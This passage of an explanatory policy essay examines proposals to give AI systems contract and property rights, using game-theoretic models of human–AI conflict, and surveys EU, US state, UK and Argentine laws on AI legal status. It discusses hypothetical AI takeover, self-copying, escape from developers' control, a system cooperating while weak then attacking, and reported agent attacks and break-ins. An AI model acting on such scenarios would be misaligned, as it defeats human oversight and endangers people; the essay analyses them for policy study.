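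An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own projects. At present nobody could enforce that agreement, and the AI's owner could take the computing time back. A contract between humans and AIs never to attack each other wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left and nobody to bring the case. Small contracts avoid this problem, since a court could enforce each one if AIs had contract and property rights.

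Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. Each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and exchanges continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. The AI also needs property rights, or anyone could seize what it had earned. It needs the right to sue for deliberate harm too, or someone could threaten to destroy it if it refused an offer of work.

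These rights would take a lot away from owners. Suppose a later version of the furniture maker's purchasing agent had them and bought the firm's timber in exchange for 20 hours of server time a week. The firm couldn't take back the hours the agent had earned, keep the income from its other work or delete it without risking a lawsuit. As a customer rather than an owner, the firm could direct the agent only as far as their contract allowed, although it could still take its business elsewhere.

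Salib and Goldstein cite research on people as evidence that trade reduces conflict. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but none of these traders could copy themselves or expect to become far more capable than the other side within a few years.

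### How much trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 exchanges ignores discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the players are patient. If each exchange counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), so no number of exchanges is worth more than 5,000 unless δ is above 0.9994.

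In their model, an attacker also ends up with a total of 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker could probably keep its earlier profits and seize the other side's resources. The prospect of future trade deters it, so a long history of successful deals would not by itself make an attack less attractive.

A simpler calculation, which is not in their article, takes both points into account. Suppose each side still gets 3,000 by leaving the other alone, and trade adds t at the start of each year for as long as peace lasts. Leaving a peaceful opponent alone then beats attacking it if

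3,000 + t/(1 − δ) > 5,000

or, more simply, if t/(1 − δ) exceeds 2,000. When δ is 0.95 a year, trade must be worth more than 100 a year. If there is also a 20% chance each year that trade will end, perhaps because a new government repeals the rights, δ in effect falls to 0.76 and the threshold rises to 480. Insecure rights therefore require much more trade to keep the peace.

Even a large amount of trade doesn't eliminate the danger. If humans are about to attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein say the same of their own model. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will and to attack if the other won't.

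Each side must therefore be confident enough that the other is peaceful. If p is the probability that the other side is peaceful, and T = t/(1 − δ) is the total value of future trade, then staying peaceful is worth p(3,000 + T) and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Peace is the better choice when p is greater than 1,000/(T − 1,000).

| Yearly gain from trade, with δ at 0.95 | Value of all future trade | Confidence needed that the other side is peaceful |
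|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | Even certainty leaves attack and peace equally good |
| 110 | 2,200 | More than 83% |
| 150 | 3,000 | More than 50% |
| 300 | 6,000 | More than 20% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is the natural choice because its payoff is so much higher, and that granting AI systems rights would show them that people intend to cooperate. The worked example in their appendix gives weaker support for this. Mutual cooperation yields 12, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 10, and mutual attack yields 2. A player who thought the other equally likely to cooperate or attack would expect 6 from either choice, although Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the only risk-dominant equilibrium.

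### Whether people would still have anything to sell

Trade maintains peace only while AI systems want something from people. Once AI systems owned whatever resources they could use better than people, people would mainly have their work left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems might keep buying human work even after becoming better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, losing $500 in fees. She instead hires an accountant who takes an hour but charges $300.

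An AI wouldn't be short of time the way a person is, since it could run more copies of itself. It might be short of chips, and if so it could save chip time by paying people to look after its servers. But if it were short of energy, people would be competing with it for power, and it would do better to seize the supply than to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights would then no longer protect anyone.

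Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a robot repair takes two hours of chip time, and each hour is worth $500 to the AI. The AI would pay a person up to $1,000 for the repair. If chips became so plentiful that an hour was worth only $5, it would pay at most $10. People could still trade with the AI, but they couldn't live on what it paid.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, suggesting that a powerful AI might relieve an energy shortage by developing fusion and could pay people with medical discoveries. But the same ingenuity might also make chips cheap, removing the reason to hire people. They also suggest forbidding AI systems to improve at particular jobs that people do better. This could preserve some trade, but people would lose the cheaper services those systems might have provided.

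### Counting systems that can copy themselves

The model treats all humans as one player, but a single company can delete a system for its own profit while everyone else wants peace. Laws on AI rights would restrain such a company only in the countries that passed them. Treating all AI systems as one player may be more realistic. Salib and Goldstein point out that even millions of copies of the first such system would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. They leave open how to tell one AI system from another in general.

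Courts would soon have to decide which copies of an AI system count as the same legal person. Suppose a translation agent with $10,000 makes 99 copies of itself. If the law treats each copy as a separate person, the original can keep the money while a copy with no money makes contracts with customers and breaks them. If the law instead treats everything that runs on the same weights as one person, a furniture maker's agent would owe the debts of every other agent built on the same downloaded model, including those run by strangers.

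A court also can't assume that similar agents will act alike, since some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Punishing every agent equally would give each one little reason to refuse.

A more workable rule, modelled on the Roman slave's fund, might treat each registered fund as one party to a contract, however many copies acted for it. This would settle most questions about debt, as long as a system couldn't abandon an empty fund and open another. It would help less with the right to sue over deletion, because if 100 copies share one fund and a server company deletes one copy, it isn't clear that anybody has suffered a loss.

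Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce without oversight, because the copies could soon outnumber humans many times over and shift the balance of power. They would also deny AI systems comprehensive privacy and a right to improve themselves, since either could let a system become much stronger before people noticed.

### Property without human labour

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi relies less on trade. An AI system that owns property has an interest in preserving the legal system that protects its property, and would have more to lose by rebelling. Assadi argues that this interest could deter violent seizure even when it would be easy, because every owner fears that once seizure becomes normal, their own property may be taken next.

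If this is right, people could be safe even with no work to sell. They could live on rent, interest and dividends from what they already owned, as long as AI systems respected their property rights. People who own nothing would still need support from others, so the property rights Assadi relies on would protect the existing distribution of wealth better than they would protect people in general.

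A historical case that Salib and Goldstein cite partly supports this argument. In Portugal, the Inquisition confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't recover it, and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The seizures therefore damaged trade well beyond their victims, as Assadi would expect. But the damage didn't make the Inquisition stop. Its targets were also largely clear, so many other owners had less reason to fear seizure. AI systems might likewise decide that only human property was open to seizure.

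Fear of being next also requires several independent owners. If all powerful AI systems were copies of one model and acted together, none would have another owner to fear. Salib and Goldstein's model can still work in that case if the AI needs human labour. Assadi's argument doesn't need people to be useful, but it does need many AI systems that depend on one another's restraint.

Assadi also considers how developers would recover the costs of training and running AI systems that kept their own wages. Companies would have to persuade the systems to hand over enough to cover those costs, which he thinks would give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. A company would notice missing payments sooner than a subtle flaw in a system's goals. But it could be content with a system that paid reliably and treated everyone else badly. Some companies might also build fewer systems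 if they couldn't count on the payments.

### Systems stronger than the state

Companies generally obey court orders because the state is stronger than they are. A company that could ignore the courts without serious consequences might well do so, and critics of AI rights expect the same of a powerful AI. On this view, private law rights would work only while people could have enforced their wishes anyway, so they would fail when people needed them most.

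Salib and Goldstein argue that law coordinates the judges, police officers and company directors who would otherwise keep treating AI systems as property, though they don't claim it can produce whatever result lawmakers want. Law could also help humans and AI systems settle on cooperation when cooperation and conflict are both possible. They agree that rights would make no difference to an AI that could overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself, because humans would die either way.

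Much depends on what happens before an AI reaches that point. In another example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from war, and people could keep the peace only by letting it have at least that much. The law might survive, but its terms would have to change with the balance of power.

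People could improve those terms by making war more destructive for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. If war would destroy half of all resources instead of a fifth, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would expect to end up with only 45% of the original resources. But such a system might go off by accident. And because an off switch is a way to attack AI systems, building one could convince them that people were preparing to attack, which is especially dangerous in a stag hunt.

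### A peaceful transfer of wealth and power

AI systems with property could end up with most of the world's wealth without attacking anyone. If they began with 1% of it, and their holdings grew by 20% a year while human wealth grew by 5%, they would own more than people within 35 years. People would by then be over five times richer than at the start, but governments might depend on AI systems for most of their revenue and pay more attention to their interests.

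Denying AI systems the vote might not prevent this, because money can buy influence in other ways. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants can keep secure contract and property rights without political rights, because governments gain from trading with them. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. People who lived on capital would be rather like retirees. But workers who pay for pensions generally expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems would have no such reason to support people.

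Taxes on AI earnings could slow the transfer and fund support for people who own no capital, but very high taxes would reduce what AI systems gain from peace. In the stag hunt above, a tax that cut an AI's yearly gain from 150 to 110 would raise how confident it must be in humans' peaceful intentions from 50% to 83%.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderate-power AI system used them to become a high-power one. It might cooperate while vulnerable, spend its earnings on weapons or research, and attack once people could no longer resist. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and regulators could require them to disclose how they used their computing power.

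Penalties could work because these systems would have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein want each penalty to reflect how far a violation moved the system towards escaping control, since a secret laboratory, for example, may do no measurable harm before it succeeds. A regulator would still have to find the laboratory and estimate how much power the system had gained, and a penalty that was too low would not deter violations.

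Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. This conclusion depends heavily on their initial prisoner's dilemma, in which a moderate-power system without rights is almost certain to attack, so rights can only delay or prevent a conflict. If the owner could have kept the system under control for years, or the system would never have attacked, giving it money could create a new danger.

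### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems should have contract and property rights by the time the first one reaches moderate power, and preferably earlier. People could still control a weaker system that had rights. Granting rights early would also be a convincing signal, because people would be giving up profits they could have taken by force. A promise made after AI systems had become dangerous would be easier to dismiss as a reaction to fear.

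It may be hard to recognise that moment when it comes, especially if a model can cross the threshold when its developer reduces its safeguards, as an OpenAI model may have done in July. A law that granted rights at moderate power would have to specify whether a model gained or lost those rights when its safeguards changed.

Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems these rights once they can reliably use them to their own benefit. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains, and AI systems still sometimes make them too. A customer recently talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. An AI system that traded this badly with its own money would soon have nothing to lose, so the rights would give it little reason to remain peaceful.

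Rights granted too early could be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would unite against them despite those rights. That is probably true, but if people would respond to one system's attack by withdrawing rights from all of them, each peaceful system's property would depend on the conduct of systems it couldn't control. A law that withdrew rights only from the attackers would give peaceful systems more assurance, but courts would first have to agree on how to tell one system from another.

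## Laws and bills that choose a legal status for AI

No legislature is known to have given AI systems the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. The European Parliament considered a limited legal status for robots and then dropped it. Legislators in several American states have voted to rule out legal personhood for AI, while Argentina's government wants to let AI systems run companies without becoming legal persons themselves. The wording of these texts and their sponsors' stated reasons show that legislators seldom feared an agent that its owner couldn't stop.

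### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but one was to eventually treat the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution had no legal force, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

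The Parliament mainly wanted robots to have a legal status that would let them pay for harm they caused. It worried that a robot might learn so much after its sale that a victim couldn't trace the harm to anyone's mistake. As a way to compensate victims, electronic personality was closer to Pagallo's digital *peculium* than to human rights.

Bryson and her co-authors objected that owners would use such persons as shields. In 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics argued in an open letter to the Commission that the Parliament had overestimated what even advanced robots could do. They also thought that no existing kind of legal personality would suit a robot, because a human being's status would bring human rights and a company's status presupposes people who represent and direct the company. The last point is a good reason not to copy company law, but it doesn't solve the Parliament's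 problem, which arises when nobody is effectively directing the robot.

In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the European Parliament reversed its position and said AI systems don't need legal personality, because harm involving them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 accordingly places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

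The 2020 argument would hold even if nobody could control the system, because somebody would still have built it. The AI Act depends more on control, because it requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems. For a moderate-power system, a provider could meet that requirement only by showing that the stop button would work even if the system tried to avoid being stopped.

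### What counts as a manufacturer's control

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes control part of the test for liability. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if they were careful. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

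Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it first supplied the product. That made sense for a saw, which the maker doesn't touch after selling it. The new directive limits this defence while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it changes the product, authorises someone else to change it, or can supply software updates.

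Suppose a family buys an AI agent that manages their house. The manufacturer later sends an update that makes the agent turn off the heating during a frost, and a pipe bursts. The manufacturer would be liable even though the agent worked properly when the family bought it. It could also be liable if it knew about the fault and failed to send an update that would have kept the house safe.

This kind of control is much narrower than practical control, since a manufacturer may be able to send updates to an agent without being able to make it behave. Losing the ability to direct a product therefore doesn't by itself release the manufacturer from liability. If the household agent accepted every update but kept turning off the heating, its manufacturer would still have control under the directive and would still have to pay.

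The case is harder when the manufacturer can't reach the product at all, because the agent has copied itself to a stranger's server or the developer has published the weights. Control in the directive's sense may then have ended, and the manufacturer could argue that the agent became defective only afterwards. But the directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and its recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. A tendency to escape would also probably have been present before the agent left the manufacturer's control.

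The manufacturer might have more success with another defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for a system whose goals nobody can inspect, but it would be less persuasive for escapes from test environments, which developers have known about since at least the summer of 2026.

The directive also leaves out many of the losses described so far. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. The furniture maker couldn't use it to recover the cost of the oak contract, nor could Hugging Face recover the cost of a break-in. Both would have to rely on contracts or national law.

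### Personhood ruled out in American states

Idaho's legislature ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since done the same. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states where legislators have introduced or passed such measures. These measures differ in what they forbid.

| State | Effect of the text | Latest known position |
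|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Nobody may grant personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | AI cannot be a legal person | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | No government body may grant AI legal personhood or recognise it | Enacted in 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines | Enacted in April 2026 |
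| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights | Passed by the House in 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" under state law | Reported as pending in June 2026, after the regular session had ended |
| Ohio | AI cannot be a person, own property or run a company, and owners or users answer for harm | In committee in July 2026; lapses at the end of the year unless passed |

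The Missouri bill has probably lapsed, because the state's legislature adjourns in May and sponsors have to file unfinished bills again the next year. The Regulatory Review also listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months after it had become law, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

Some of these measures have little to do with AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. A state representative responded with a bill against granting legal status to nonhuman entities, which he described as an answer to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill listed AI with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review found the same 11 categories in bills from South Carolina and Missouri, all copied from Utah's law.

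Other sponsors did have AI in mind. In Tennessee, they cited robots that companies had appointed as chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, worried about people trying to marry AI companions and companies blaming accidents on their software. He called AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

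That is the tool framing in its simplest form, and Maynard shares Bryson's worry about blame. But a statute that only denies personhood doesn't make anybody responsible. If the tax-filing program operated in Idaho without an owner, it would not be a person, and its customers would still have nobody to sue. These statutes also have little effect on AI-run companies, because a company is already a legal person and the AI system that runs it doesn't need to be one.

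The Regulatory Review's main criticism is that the bans have no expiry date and no provision for scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have set its ban to expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Legislatures can repeal the bans at any time, but the bans can last a long time if nobody has a reason to revisit them. Utah's may be tested sooner, because the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged it, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

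Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill 94 to 2. The bill then didn't get through the Senate, along with many unrelated bills, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal officials to discourage state regulation of AI, but Maynard didn't think the order covered his proposals, and he plans to bring some of them back.

### Ohio's definition of an owner

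Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from marrying, holding property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. Its sponsor, Republican Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, according to Fox News.

Under the bill, anything an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. This is close to Fagan's rule of accession, but the developer, deployer and operator may be three different people. If the furniture maker's agent started a profitable business of its own, the bill has no rule for deciding whether the profits would belong to the furniture maker or to the company that trained the original model.

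Under the bill, responsibility for harm would fall on the owner or user "who directed or employed the AI". The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise exercises authority over a system. A person who controls a system therefore counts as its owner even if someone else holds the legal title, which reverses the usual assumption that control follows from ownership. A firm couldn't avoid liability by giving its agent to a shell company while continuing to direct it.

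The definition works less well when nobody controls the AI. Creators remain owners, so an escaped agent would still have an owner, but its creator may not have "directed or employed" it in the way that caused the harm. The bill seems to try to address this by defining "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but none of its later provisions uses the term.

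Owners would also have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that might affect people's welfare, property or safety. Calling a system "aligned" would not excuse the owner. The requirement is sensible for a low-power system, but the owner of a moderate-power system might be unable to comply after deployment, so it would amount to a reason not to deploy the system.

Ohio's drafters also anticipated the liability shield. A victim could pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. This would apply to the trader who put $1,000 in an agent's fund and withdrew the profits, but it might not apply to an honest start-up that had very little money to begin with.

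The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page records three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and nothing since, as of July 2026. TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI supported it. Claggett chairs the committee that held the hearings, so a hostile chair doesn't explain the lack of a vote.

California took a simpler approach in 2025. Under Assembly Bill 316, people who develop, alter or use AI cannot escape liability by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*. The furniture maker couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had come up with the oak contract on its own. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, because the law removes only one defense and doesn't impose strict liability.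 The rule applies regardless of whether the AI is sentient or the owner had practical control over it.

### A question the Law Commission left open

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales for the government, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. It was concerned that an AI system could cause harm for which no person or company is liable. One possible solution, which it called potentially radical, was to give some AI systems legal personality.

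The Commission made no recommendation. It doubted that existing systems were advanced enough to justify such a change, but thought the option worth discussing because AI is developing quickly. A legislature that chose it would have to decide which systems qualified, how they would hold money to pay claims, and how to stop developers from using them to avoid liability.

The Commission and the 2017 European Parliament were first concerned that victims might go uncompensated, whereas American bill sponsors were mostly concerned that people might claim too much for AI. This difference helps explain why personhood was seen as a possible remedy in Europe but as a loophole in Oklahoma.

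### Argentina's automated companies

On 1 June 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 company law. The bill would let companies write most of their own rules and complete their paperwork online. Its best-known clause, article 14, would create the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, such a company does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation.

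An official close to Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's deregulation minister, gave elDiarioAR the example of an algorithm that writes news articles (*El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*). He said a newspaper could hire the algorithm's company like any other supplier, and the company would pay for any harm out of its own assets. He also said Argentina would be a pioneer, although Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands already had laws for similar companies.

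Milei described the idea in the Financial Times as a "non-human corporation", in which AI agents or robots would exercise independent judgement. But corporate lawyers told CNA that, under the bill, an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped to write the bill, said that automated companies already existed in some form, and gave supermarkets without cashiers as an example.

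His example fits the definition well, because article 14 is about labour rather than who makes the decisions. A shop with no staff could qualify even if it has a board of five people, while a company whose AI system makes every important decision might not qualify if it employs one person as a cleaner.

Accounts differ on how much human involvement the original text required. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that it would have let AI agents replace people on company boards, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said they would amend the bill to require that identifiable humans be responsible for automated companies. That suggests the first version was at least unclear on this point.

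The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run on rules recorded in a blockchain and let members vote with digital tokens. Even a DAO would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it is formed. Token holders would have to identify themselves. The president's office said DAOs that prefer anonymity could continue to operate outside the scheme, but without its legal benefits. The government is therefore offering limited liability in exchange for some accountability, which is a better approach than issuing an order that anonymous organisations could ignore.

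The bill would not make any AI system a legal person. The company would hold the rights and the money, and would presumably own or license the system that ran it. The AI could in practice use a bank account and make contracts, but it would have no legal claim against the company if the shareholders decided to delete it. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, this would do little to discourage a moderate-power system from attacking first. The arrangement seems to be meant for low-power systems, where courts can fine the company and administrators can switch off the AI.

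### The administrator's working day

The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised the plan, arguing that giving AI too much power could reduce corporate accountability. A defender of the bill can reply that the company, like any other, would be liable for harm its AI caused. This reply is fair, since human-run companies also go bankrupt without paying everything they owe.

Suppose the company in the official's example has $20,000 in assets and publishes a false story that costs a surgeon $300,000 in earnings. The company owes her the full amount but can pay only $20,000. An equally poor company with a human reporter could pay no more, but she could also sue the reporter. The reporter, knowing this, might have checked the story, or an editor might have refused to run it. An automated company has no reporter to sue and no reporter or editor to stop the story, so she would lose more than one would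 expect from Argentina's ordinary rules on limited liability.

The human administrator is supposed to fill the gap. If the company publishes 2,000 articles a day and the administrator spends a minute on each, supervising one day's output takes more than 33 hours. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the administrator has formal authority but very little real authority. A court might excuse him because the job was impossible, or hold him liable for accepting it. Liability would give administrators a reason to insist on slower systems, automatic checks or a limit on what the company publishes, but it would also make administrators harder to recruit.

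Bullrich's amendment would make it easier to find the responsible human, but naming that person wouldn't give them more time or the surgeon more money. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital could help provide the money. Yonathan Arbel, who researches AI at the University of Alabama's law school, suggested to CNA that the bill should also specify a digital identity for AI agents. People and companies dealing with an agent could then tell whose it was, much as they could with Blycha and colleagues' registry.

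In July, the president's office said that no company or investment commitment was connected to the bill, though a lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires had received more than a dozen inquiries about it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, called the proposal bold but thought removing human agency entirely would be "too wild a first step".

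The bill appears to have entered December without Senate approval. Sturzenegger defended it before a Senate committee in June, where critics raised questions about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The Senate's last ordinary session of the year, in late November, dealt with gambling, rural vandalism and electoral reform, and neither Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) nor Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* mentions a vote on the bill. The government sets the agenda for extraordinary sessions and could include the bill.

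### Public opinion and legislators' votes

Surveys offer some evidence of what the public would accept, but few cover ownership. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed about 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it. Both questions were about hypothetical sentient AI, so the answers don't show how many people would let an ordinary AI purchasing agent keep its earnings, or whom they would hold responsible if it signed a ruinous contract.

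The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The estimate is relevant to Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient, but not to whether owners can control their systems.

Votes by legislators are firmer evidence of what is politically acceptable, because the resulting laws bind people. Tennessee's House approved its definition of a person by 93 votes to 2, so a proposal to give AI systems property rights there would meet strong opposition. Even Argentina's government, which is eager to advertise companies without humans, has moved towards naming humans who are responsible for them. These votes and amendments reflect the AI systems and worries of their time, and opinion could change if automated companies became common or an AI system did serious damage.

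The votes are not evidence that owners control their AI systems either. Tennessee's legislators were deciding what a word means in the state's code, and an AI agent could be just as hard to stop after the vote as before. A legal duty can improve control indirectly, by giving owners a reason to spend money on monitoring or to leave a dangerous system switched off. To find out whether a law had done this, someone would need to compare how often owners lost control before and after it took effect.

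Ohio's bill would provide some of the necessary records by requiring owners and developers to tell the authorities promptly about AI incidents that caused death, significant injury or major property damage. But it would miss many relevant incidents. For example, it probably wouldn't require a report if an agent broke into a government portal and copied files without damaging anything.
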